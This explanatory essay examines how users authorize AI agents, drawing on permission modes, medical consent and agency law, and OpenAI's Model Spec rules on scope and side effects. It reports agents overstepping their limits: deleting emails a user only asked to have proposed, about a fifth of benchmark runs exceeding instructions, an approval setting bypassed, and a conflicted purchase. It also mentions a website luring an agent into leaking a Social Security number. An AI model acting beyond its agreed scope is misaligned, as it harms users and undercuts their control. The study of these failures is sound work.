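# What Users Understand When They Authorize AI Agents: Tools, Sub-Agents and Informed Permission

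## What can an AI agent do, and what does a user authorize?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs such as a mail client, a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a request with text, an agent can also open files, send messages and spend money. Programmers use agents to write and run code. Other people use them to reserve restaurant tables, plan trips and organize their email, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). *Meta's new AI can read your emails, spend your money* (Lacsina, 2026) describes Muse, a personal agent from Meta that can also make purchases.

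Usually the user permits all this with a typed sentence, a setting or a click, often before anyone knows which steps the task will take.

### The loop and the software around it

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends this text to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which can then request another call based on the result or end the turn with a message.

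The model produces text, and a separate program, which engineers call the harness, carries out any tool calls in that text. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* stresses that the model never runs anything itself.

The loop explains why users tend to give permission before they know what an agent will do. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude works through the receipts until the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it might ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive at the user's company. Nothing in the original request suggested that Claude would need the shared drive. Longer tasks can involve many such unexpected steps. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool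 calls in a single turn, after which the user may read one sentence about a file the agent has added.

The harness also enforces permissions. Before it runs a call, it can check the call against the user's settings and allow it, refuse it, or ask the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several layers of permission controls. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, a rule that denies a tool blocks it whatever else the user has chosen. The mode, a general setting for the session, may approve the call outright. In the most cautious everyday mode, Claude Code instead checks the call against the user's list of pre-approved actions, as Anthropic's developer documentation sets out, and asks the user about most edits, commands and network connections that the list does not cover. A sandbox, a closed-off area for running commands, can then limit what an action reaches.

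Some limits exist only as text. Codex gives the model a written description of which folders it may write to and when it should ask the user. This text can influence the model but cannot block a call. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent instructed to act as a research analyst that could still write a valid order to a stockbroker. Stopping the order requires a check outside the model. Codex's sandbox is such a check, but Bolin notes that it covers only Codex's own command-line tool and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

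### What lies within an agent's reach

An agent's action space is everything it can do in a given setting, through its tools and through other agents it can call. Anthropic points out that the same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. The action space can also change during a session, because some outside providers can change which tools they offer while the agent is working.

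*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published when GPT-4 was its leading model, already proposed limiting which actions an agent can take and requiring approval for some of them. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The cost of the ticket is an extreme case of a side effect, which is a change or cost that an action causes besides the result the user asked for. A mild case would be an agent that marks unread messages as read while searching a mailbox.

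An agent may also start or call another agent, known as a sub-agent, to do part of the task. The agent that received the user's request is the lead agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* counts the calling agent as a user, so an agent may receive instructions from a user that is not a person. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is the specialist's user.

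How much an agent can do is separate from how often it consults its user. An agent with only a calculator can run all day without supervision, in an example from the same essay, while one with many tools may keep consulting its user. When an agent does ask, it usually shows an approval prompt, a request during the work for the user to allow or deny one action. A standing permission covers future actions of a given kind without a new prompt. Both options can appear on the same card. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Allow once" and "Always allow" among the possible buttons. If the agent is asking to send an email, "Allow once" approves that email. "Always allow", on the personal accounts where OpenAI offers it, approves the app's supported actions from then on.

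### Capability, settings, request and belief

Older software did what its developers had written, so people could infer much of a program's behavior from its permissions. Security practice came to treat authorization as a substitute for trust. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agents, argues that this substitution fails for agents, because what an agent is permitted to do may differ from what it should do.

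It helps to distinguish capability, settings, request and belief. Capability is what the agent is technically able to do. The settings determine what the harness and connected services allow it to do. The request is what the user asked for, and the belief is what the user thinks the agent may do.

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mail, calendar and web browser, and to a payment card saved in the browser. The user types "sort out my inbox". The mail connection lets the assistant read, send, file and trash messages, but not immediately and permanently delete them. Google offers this combination of permissions to outside apps. The user has set the assistant to ask before sending anything and to do everything else in the mailbox without asking. No setting covers the browser, which is not signed in to the mail account.

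| Possible action | Capability | Settings | Request | User's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive newsletters | Able | Goes through without a prompt | Included | It may |
| Move old promotions to the trash | Able | Goes through without a prompt | Unclear | It will show a list first |
| Decline a meeting by email | Able | Needs a prompt | Unclear | It may, if it asks |
| Pay an overdue bill found in the mail | Able, with browser and card | Goes through, since no setting covers it | Not included | The thought never arose |
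| Erase messages at once, skipping the trash | Not able | Would go through without a prompt | Not included | It might, and this is a worry |

Only the newsletters pose no problem. The bill is the worst case, and no one made a decision about it. The user may have connected the card for shopping without thinking of it in connection with mail. The last row shows the opposite mismatch, in which a user fears something the assistant cannot do. None of the four reliably contains another.

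Researchers have most often measured the gap between what an agent can do and what a user asks it to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but by then it has archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Nothing important is gone, but the agent has done something she only asked it to propose.

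To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instruction, and developed 286 test tasks from them. For each task they specified in advance the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. They deliberately left the agents technically able to take those actions, because being able to delete files is not the same as having permission to delete them. In 6,864 runs with four models, the agents exceeded the instruction 19.2% of the time. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing a task did not indicate that the agent had kept to the instruction. On matched pairs of tasks, the agents exceeded the instruction in 17.9% of runs where doing so caused direct harm and 20.8% where it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

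Zhang and colleagues infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one. That inference seems too strong, because they derived their tasks from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each task puts the agent under some pressure. The rate in ordinary use could well be lower. But they counted only the actions they had listed beforehand, so they would have missed any others.

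Even a user who reads every permission label can reasonably form a false belief about what an agent will do without asking. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With a permission in the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the technical record of the call was tagged as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner concluded that a second AI model sometimes reviews such actions in the user's place. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser, and the agent opened Gmail there although it needed permission to do so outside that mode. Companies revise these products constantly, so both behaviors may have changed since.

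### The acts by which users authorize

Typing a request is the most common way to authorize an agent, and the vaguest. A request to "sort out" something may or may not include permission to delete. The wording can still affect what happens much later. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the request. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why it had not sought approval for the email draft, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the reply fits what they saw. A request can also state limits. OpenAI uses the term "scope of autonomy" for the agreed limits within which an agent may act without asking again.

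To connect an account, the user signs in with a provider such as Google and approves a list of permissions on the provider's screen. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users that they can connect fewer Google apps but must approve every requested permission for the ones they select. Changing ChatGPT's permission settings later does not withdraw the access. To do that, the user has to disconnect the account. IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, observes that this way of connecting accounts assumes a user who is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the outset. That assumption fits poorly with an agent that works out its steps as it goes. Users also have a reason to connect more, because personal agents become more capable with more access, as CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your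 money and data?* (2026) notes.

A user may also choose a mode, which settles a whole class of permission questions at once. Claude Code's modes range from Manual, in which the agent asks before most consequential actions, to one that bypasses nearly all prompts. The modes' names don't fully describe what they allow. For example, "accept edits" also lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking, which not everyone would count as an edit. Some users never choose a mode, because recent versions start in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Claude Code shows a notice the first time, but these users authorize the mode, if at all, only by leaving the default unchanged.

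Clicking "allow" on an approval prompt can grant more than one permission, even though it looks like the clearest way to authorize an action because the action is shown on the screen. When Claude Code presents a plan for a task, one of the answers approves the plan and also switches the session to auto mode. With that one answer, the user authorizes both what the agent will do and how closely anyone will check it.

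Finally, a user can write a rule, such as one that always lets the agent run a certain command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to pre-approve shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company found that 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules that allow programs in a language such as Python. Anthropic regards the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent in practice, because a Python program can itself delete files or start other programs. Someone who wrote the Python rule may well have thought it was narrower than allowing any command.

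Researchers are also working on systems that would set permissions without any explicit act by the user. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, five predict the user's permissions from the context, typically from the request or the state of the task. This would spare users a lot of clicking, but it would also make the agent's limits depend on a guess about what the user would have allowed.

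Shavit and colleagues write that a company deploying an agent has to ensure that users have enough context to understand the implications of what they approve. They were discussing approval prompts, but users can also lack that context when they type a request, connect an account, choose a mode or set a rule, and the agent may not act until hours or weeks later. Informed authorization is permission from someone who understands, well enough for the stakes, what it allows. When do users understand that much as they type a request, choose a setting or click to approve?

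## How much must a user understand for an authorization to count as informed?

Patients and clients permitted things they only partly understood long before AI agents existed. Medical ethics and agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, each have a standard for when such permission counts. Medical ethicists mostly look at what the patient knows, whereas in agency law the answer depends mainly on what the person acting for the client could reasonably believe.

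### Disclosure, understanding and free choice

Most accounts of informed consent in medicine require that the doctor disclose the relevant facts and that the patient understand them, be capable of deciding, and choose freely. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp base such conditions on autonomy, so that valid consent is a person's own authorization of what happens to them. But they don't strictly require disclosure, as Tom Dougherty notes in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020). The patient has to understand the treatment's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives, but may have learned this elsewhere, as a patient who is also a surgeon might have.

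With agents too, what a user understands can differ from what the permission screen discloses. An engineer who built a mail connection already knows what it does and can authorize its use without reading the screen. Another user may scroll through the same screen, click "allow" and learn nothing. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) extends informed consent to AI agents that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa. It recommends a spoken notice from a health worker or a short statement in the local language rather than a long technical form, which it argues achieves disclosure "in name only".

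When people pick a product themselves, free choice is usually an easier condition to meet than understanding. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. By that definition, an app that requires every permission it lists doesn't coerce its users, because they can decline and be no worse off. An employee whose boss requires the app may have less choice.

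### What a reasonable person would want to know

In 1959 the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk with back pain. Spence did not tell him that about one in a hundred such operations leads to paralysis. He later called the risk "a very slight possibility" and said mentioning it might deter patients from surgery they needed. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. Within hours he could not move his legs, and he still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

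In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial and ruled that what patients should hear depends on which risks are material, not on medical custom. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's situation, as far as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably give it weight in deciding on the treatment. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material. The court did not require "full" disclosure, because doctors cannot discuss every remote risk and patients rarely need them to. Doctors may also leave out dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, such as infection.

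The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her because, in the doctor's view, most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The court ruled that doctors must also disclose a risk if they know, or should know, that it would matter to the particular patient, even if it would not matter to most. It said that whether a risk is material depends on its effect on the patient's life and the available alternatives as well as its percentage. It added that doctors do not fulfill their duty by "bombarding" the patient with technical information or by routinely collecting a signature.

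Much of this carries over to agents. A reasonable user doesn't need to know about every folder an agent will open, but would want to know that it can pay bills with a saved card. A small chance that it deletes the only copy of a thesis matters more than a large chance that it misspells a name.

The exemption for common knowledge applies less well to agents. Most adults know that surgery can cause infection, but there is no comparable common knowledge about agents, and what people do know goes out of date as companies revise their products. A user's reasonable understanding, meaning what an ordinary person could grasp about the action space from common knowledge and from what they were shown, therefore depends heavily on the latter. It is worth showing users that agents sometimes do more than they are asked, as Zhang and colleagues found. Even if this is rare in ordinary use, a reasonable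 user would probably give it some weight before connecting a bank account.

The court in *Canterbury* also assumed that the doctor could learn about the patient's background and condition. A software company writes one permission screen for millions of people, before any of them has typed a request. The agent receives the request and could explain the risks in conversation, but it may not yet be able to predict which steps the task will require.

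Some risks are still unknown to everyone. Dougherty compares a researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900, unaware of the danger, with one who did so in 2000 and didn't mention the danger. Only the second failed to disclose something. The developer of an agent may likewise be blameless for not describing a failure that no one has seen, but the user is still ignorant of it. The reasonable-person standard determines what the better-informed party must disclose, and a company could meet it even if the user understood none of the disclosure.

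### Agreeing to an action under a description

A user who understands every word of an authorization may still not have agreed to everything that follows from it. In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people consent to an action under some description of it. A patient who does not realize that A involves B can agree to A without agreeing to B. She can also agree to C without agreeing to D, even if doctors know that C causes D.

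O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue after a child's death and later learned that the hospital had removed whole organs. Organs consist of tissue, but the parents objected that they had never agreed to organ removal, and O'Neill writes that as a point of logic they were right.

A programmer who turns on Claude Code's "accept edits" mode without knowing that it covers deletions has not agreed to deletions, even though her settings allow them. Similarly, if she pre-approves Python programs without realizing what they can do, she has not agreed to the consequences.

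A longer description would not solve the problem. O'Neill points out that anyone can expand a description endlessly, and that the reader stops following well before the end. But doctors also cannot assume that a patient who agrees to an action agrees to everything it involves. She thinks the purpose of consent is to ensure that nobody deceives or coerces the patient, so her solution is to give the patient a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more and to withdraw. No one has deceived a patient who could have asked for more and chose not to. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, likewise argue that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

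Companies could easily give users a short summary that opens into more detail. Making withdrawal effective is harder. O'Neill concedes that she cannot have her appendix put back once it has been removed, and an agent may send fifty emails before its user finds the stop button. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts and argue that one-time consent fits agents poorly. They note that if a user withdraws consent partway through a task, a downstream agent may carry on as if the consent still held. When withdrawal is likely to come too late, it can't make up for a lack of information, so the user needs to know more at the start.

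A patient also needs to know about serious risks, even when nobody is deceiving or coercing them. Dougherty imagines a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter and a medic who does not speak his language. Moving him carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers, who could free him safely, carries a 10% risk that the shelter will collapse first and kill him. The medic shows by gestures that she wants to move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. He knows what she is about to do, and she has told him all she can. Dougherty argues that the refugee's consent is still not valid, because he doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the option of waiting. The medic may have to move him anyway, but she would have to justify it by his interests rather than his thumbs-up.

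Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the patient has not understood everything the doctor should mention. Dougherty agrees about lesser facts, such as the exact nature of minor side effects, but not about the major risks and the alternatives. He also suggests that a patient who cannot grasp what a side effect is may still take responsibility for it if she knows roughly how likely and how bad it is. This is encouraging for people who use agents, because they can know that a mistake might lose them a week's work without knowing how the software would make it.

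Another of Dougherty's cases resembles an open-ended request to an agent. Taylor asks to do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron agrees. If Taylor throws a punch, Cameron can reasonably object that the agreement didn't cover it. Cameron had a broad class of actions in mind and agreed to anything within it. Similarly, a user who types "sort out my inbox" does not know which messages the agent will move, but has some idea of the kinds of thing it will do, such as filing and archiving. Paying an overdue bill is probably not one of them, even though the agent in the earlier example could have paid one.

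### When an agent has authority

Agency law addresses the same open-ended requests from the agent's side. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is a widely cited summary of this law in the United States. Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal (the person giving the instructions) has asked for or implied, and also whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, a driver hired to take a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system.

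*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent has authority only if it believed, and could reasonably have believed, that its instructions covered the act. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine an agent who has to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The postal service would charge $75, but the agent has heard about recent problems with the mail and picks a courier for $95. The choice is probably authorized, whether or not the principal knows anything about couriers. If the agent spends $150, it may have to cover the extra $50.

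So an act can be within an agent's authority even if the principal didn't understand it. Riedl and Desai mention a real AI shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including fees. Suppose the user had typed "get eggs here today". A human shopper might reasonably have taken that to mean at almost any price, although the user never imagined such a bill. Conversely, a user may know that an agent can empty a mailbox and tell it not to. If the agent empties the mailbox anyway, it acts without authority, even though the user understood what it could do. The principal's understanding doesn't decide apparent authority either. That related doctrine depends on what an outsider, such as a seller, reasonably believes, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) sets out.

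People who delegate to human agents can accept this ignorance partly because the law also protects them by requiring the agent to be loyal and often making the agent liable for exceeding instructions. Riedl and Desai stress that a software agent is not a legal agent and faces no such penalties. It could ask when in doubt, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that requests for clarification burden the user and can undermine the point of delegating. Unless someone else is liable for the loss, users of AI agents have more reason to understand what they are permitting than people who delegate to human agents.

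Agency law does consider what the principal knows when the agent's interests conflict with the principal's. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's developer has a deal with the seller. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a human agent may do this only with the principal's consent, after disclosing all the material facts, unless the principal already knows them or does not want to know them. The consent must also cover either a specific act or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. This closely resembles the rule in *Canterbury*, and it suggests that an agent's good judgment can replace the user's understanding only while the agent works solely for the user.

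### A working test

The test below is a synthesis of these standards. It is not an established rule, and no court or regulator has adopted it. An authorization is informed if the user can answer five questions correctly, in their own words and in enough detail for the stakes:

1. What kinds of effect can the agent have?
2. What limits apply to it?
3. What is the worst thing that could plausibly happen?
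4. What could nobody undo?
5. How can the user stop it?

The first question comes from O'Neill's argument and the case of the surprise. Users can't list an agent's future steps, but they can know whether it will only read or also send, spend and delete. The second comes from agency law, where a limit such as the $100 for postage restricts what the agent has authority to do. With an AI agent, the user also needs to know whether software enforces the limit or the model is only instructed to follow it. The third comes from *Canterbury*, and the word "plausibly" excludes the remote risks that the court thought unnecessary to discuss.

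The last two questions concern withdrawal. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an action was allowed, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The Restatement makes a principal's revocation effective once the agent has notice of it, but stopping software may take more than notice. For instance, a ChatGPT user who relied on the permission settings to disconnect an account would get the fifth question wrong.

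The test does not require users to know the names of tools or how the model works. Nor does it require them to have read or signed anything, since people can learn the answers from a friend or from experience. Passing does not guarantee that the agent will act as it should, or that the user has judged the odds well. Someone might also recite that files could disappear without really taking it in. Studies that measure understanding are needed to find out whether ordinary users would pass.

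If the test seems too strict, the better response is to require less when less is at stake. People do hire plumbers every day without naming the worst that could happen, but most people have a fair idea of what plumbers do, and a plumber who floods the kitchen may have to pay for it. Users of agents can rely less on such familiarity or compensation.

### Why higher stakes call for more understanding

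Dougherty describes valid consent as a balance. If the bar is too low, people lose protection, and if it is too high, they miss out on dealings they would have valued. The right balance depends on what could go wrong. Suppose five minutes of reading would cut the chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.5%. If the mistake would cost $40, the reading saves 20 cents on average, and few people would bother. If it would cost $40,000, the reading saves $200. The same reasoning applies to losses that have no price, such as Canterbury's paralysis.

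In medicine, the need for thorough consent already grows with the risk and impact of the procedure, and also when the practitioner has a conflict of interest or works unsupervised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a nurse about to draw blood, who does not owe the patient a long explanation of the remote risks of a clean needle. An agent running overnight also works unsupervised.

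The stakes of a permission depend on all the actions it covers. If each payment an agent makes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to the wrong account, a user who approves one payment takes a very small risk. A standing permission for 200 such payments carries about an 18% chance of at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The standing permission therefore calls for more understanding than the single approval, although granting it may take the same single click.

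When little is at stake, rough answers are enough, and users can skip details they could easily have looked up. Dougherty accepts this kind of chosen ignorance for some facts, but not for the existence and rough size of major risks. For serious tasks, then, a user cannot decline to know the answer to the third question.

### A dinner reservation and a month of invoices

Take two requests. In one, a user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday. In the other, the office manager of a small firm gives an agent access to the company's bank account and shared drive, and types "pay this month's invoices and clear out the records we no longer need". These are answers that would pass:

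| Question | Dinner reservation | Invoices and records |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of effect | Books a table and gives the user's details to restaurants | Sends money and deletes files |
| Limits | Friday, four people, no deposit | Known suppliers, up to $5,000 each; only records over seven years old |
| Worst plausible outcome | A fee for not turning up | A large payment on a forged invoice, or the loss of records needed in a lawsuit |
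| What nobody can undo | The restaurants have the details | Money a fraudster has withdrawn; files with no backup |
| How to stop it | Tell the agent to stop, then cancel with the restaurant | End the session, disconnect the bank and cancel any scheduled payments |

Most adults could answer the questions about dinner without reading anything, except perhaps the one about their details. In a similar example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another, but the first restaurant still has the address. A reasonable diner would probably not mind, so the authorization is informed enough even if the user never thought of this. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, though, sharing the address could be the most important fact about the task. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor who knew of such a concern would have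 to tell the patient about the risk. An agent that has this information should likewise warn the user before sending anything.

Knowing that the agent can pay and delete is not enough for the office manager to give informed authorization for the whole task. She also needs to know whether "known suppliers" still covers a familiar supplier whose invoice arrives with a new account number, whether deleted records go to a trash folder and for how long, and whether payments the agent has already scheduled will still go out if she ends the session. Without this knowledge, her authorization of the whole task is not informed, however carefully she worded the request. She can still authorize the part she understands, for example by having the agent prepare the payments and list the old records while she sends the payments and deletes the records herself.

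## What do AI developers' published rules say about agreeing on scope?

The office manager would have an easier time if the agent brought up scheduled payments before it started. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should behave, including when an agent should agree on its limits with the user. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, describe intended behavior, which may differ from what an agent does.

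### A scope that both sides understand

OpenAI added two rules for agents in September 2025, after it released ChatGPT Agent, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The first requires the model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, and the second requires it to control side effects and tell the user about them. The notes compare the model to a consultant working under a written scope of work.

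The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out both rules at length. OpenAI accepts that an agent can't ask about every step, but an agent that acts alone needs a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy". This scope defines the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts (such as money spent or data accessed), and the points at which the agent must stop and ask. For the office manager, paying invoices would be a permitted sub-goal, but renegotiating them would not. The $5,000 limit would cap a side effect, and a new account number on a familiar supplier's invoice would be a reason to stop.

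The scope can come from the product's design or from negotiation. In OpenAI's example of product design, a user has linked ChatGPT to a coding app, selected an option called "auto-apply code", and asked for a fix to a memory leak. ChatGPT changes the code directly and then explains what it changed. OpenAI treats this as correct behavior, and it seems right if the user knows what the option covers. But the option's name may not reveal everything it covers, as with Claude Code's "accept edits" mode. The release notes also allow "explicit or implicit agreement", which is weaker than mutual understanding because someone can agree implicitly without noticing.

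In a negotiation, the agent proposes a scope and the user corrects or accepts it. OpenAI wants the scope to give the agent only the access the task needs and to resolve the most important uncertainties about what the user wants. It also wants the user to be spared needless questions, partly because people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything.

Once the user has agreed to a scope, the agent must keep to it, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. If the agent can't finish the task within that scope, or could do much better with a broader one, it must ask. Under a related rule on goals the user never stated, a model helping someone through difficulties with a colleague may suggest what to write but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

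OpenAI suggests storing the scope in a partly structured record, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on particular tools, and additional details in free text. The record would let the platform check, enforce and audit the scope. Software could then block any payment that would exceed the maximum cost.

Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. A standing permission such as "Always allow" has no such timer.

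OpenAI prohibits its models from hacking, deceiving, acquiring resources, starting sub-agents or modifying themselves unless "applicable instructions" explicitly authorize it. If an agent does delegate, its sub-agents must work under the same scope. The authorization can come from the user or from a developer who builds products on OpenAI's models, and the developer's instructions outrank the user's. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of the developer's instructions and may have different goals. It also sometimes uses "user" as shorthand for "user or developer". So a developer could authorize an agent to start sub-agents, and the agent would be following the rule even if the user had never heard of sub-agents, because the mutual understanding would be between the model and the developer.

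### The London trip

OpenAI illustrates negotiation with a business trip. A user asks for a trip to London for March 15–18, with flights from San Francisco, ground transportation and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the agent to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the agent sends back a list of what it intends to do and asks whether the list is right. OpenAI does not fill in a scope record for this trip, but one could look like this:

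| Field | Possible entry | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | The saved travel account, plus whatever the agent needs to search for flights, hotels and transfers | The user named the account; the rest is implied |
| `latest_time` | 24 hours after the user agrees | The agent |
| `max_cost` | $4,000 in total | The agent |
| `tool_constraints` | Use the travel account only for this trip | Implied by the request |
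| `additional_details` | Arrive March 15 and return March 18; three nights near Canary Wharf; transfers and local transport; non-stop flights | Mostly the user; the agent assumed the preference for non-stop flights |

The user never mentioned a budget or a deadline. The agent proposed both, and a user who replies "yes" adopts them. This improves on the original request, which let the agent spend through the account with no stated limit. But a proposed figure can also raise the amount people are willing to allow. A user who had expected to pay $2,500 might accept a limit of $4,000 because a ceiling looks harmless. The agent would then have authority to spend the other $1,500, and it has not promised to look for the cheapest option.

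Restating the request can also expose a misunderstanding about dates. The agent proposes to *arrive* on March 15. Non-stop flights from San Francisco usually land in London the next day, so the user would have to leave on March 14. A user who had planned to leave on the 15th can notice this before paying for the ticket.

This user could answer three of the five questions from the working test. They could say what kinds of effect the agent can have, what limits apply, and that the most they can lose is about $4,000, if the limit holds. But the agent's message doesn't say whether the bookings are refundable or how to stop the agent halfway through. That is probably good enough for an employee whose company pays, but not for someone spending their own savings on a trip that might fall through. One more line about refunds would help that person more than a longer list of tools.

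The message also doesn't specify what the agent should do if the best itinerary costs $4,200. Under OpenAI's rules the agent would have to ask the user, but only a user who knows those rules can count on that. The 24 hours could also be both the deadline and the shutdown timer. If so, the agent could shut down after buying the flights but before finding a hotel, leaving the trip only partly booked.

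### Side effects, even of explicit instructions

OpenAI's rule on side effects covers cases like the half-booked trip. Before an irreversible step, the agent should plan for its own failure or a sudden shutdown, for example by making a backup, doing a dry run or writing down what it has done and how to reverse it. It should also prefer steps it can reverse itself over those the user would have to reverse.

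OpenAI's list of side effects includes purchases, emails and deletions, as well as gaining new permissions, delegating to a sub-agent, and sending sensitive data in a web request. In one example, a website invites the agent to check a user's eligibility for a tax credit by putting their Social Security number in a web address. The user would see only a lookup, but the agent would have sent the number to a stranger. OpenAI also notes that producing text can take up the user's time and cost them money.

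OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks an agent to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails. In the response OpenAI approves of, the agent offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Although the user asked for both actions, OpenAI classes it as a violation if the agent starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk without showing what this will affect or checking borderline cases.

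O'Neill's point about descriptions helps explain why this might be sensible. A user who agreed to the deletion of "old promotional emails" may not have agreed to lose a voucher or a ticket that arrived in an airline's marketing email. But the check also means that someone who knows what is in the folder and wants it gone has to say so twice. OpenAI also tells the model to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. Where doubt remains, the agent may make assumptions that would be acceptable on any plausible reading of the request, as long as it avoids significant risks that the user has not approved. That leaves a lot to the model's judgment, and two careful models could handle the same request differently.

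### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The release notes give only its title. Going by the title, the section is relevant to the first two questions of the working test, because a model that accurately described its own tools and limits could answer those questions in conversation. Users would still need a way to check the answers, because models can be wrong about themselves.

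A larger revision followed on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is organized around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, but most of the guidance on style has been removed.

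The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to infer what people intend. This could reduce the number of questions an agent asks, since one that remembers the user's last three trips need not ask about non-stop flights. It also makes the scope harder for the user to see, because part of it would depend on something they typed months ago and have forgotten.

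In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous version and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. He noted a new rule that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. The model must also support attempts to oversee, correct or stop it. It may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's actual decision. That last rule may be the most valuable addition for authorization, since it bars an agent from treating a guess as permission. The wording of the October 2025 scope section, including the record and the timer, may have been changed or dropped.

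In 2025, OpenAI's rule on controlling and communicating side effects was a root-level rule, meaning that nobody could override it in a conversation. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives the example of a request for help making a bomb, where hard safety boundaries take priority over the user's wishes. The changelog for the new version lists the side-effects rule as user-level, which makes it a default that a user or developer can explicitly set aside. The instruction to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a test, remains at root level.

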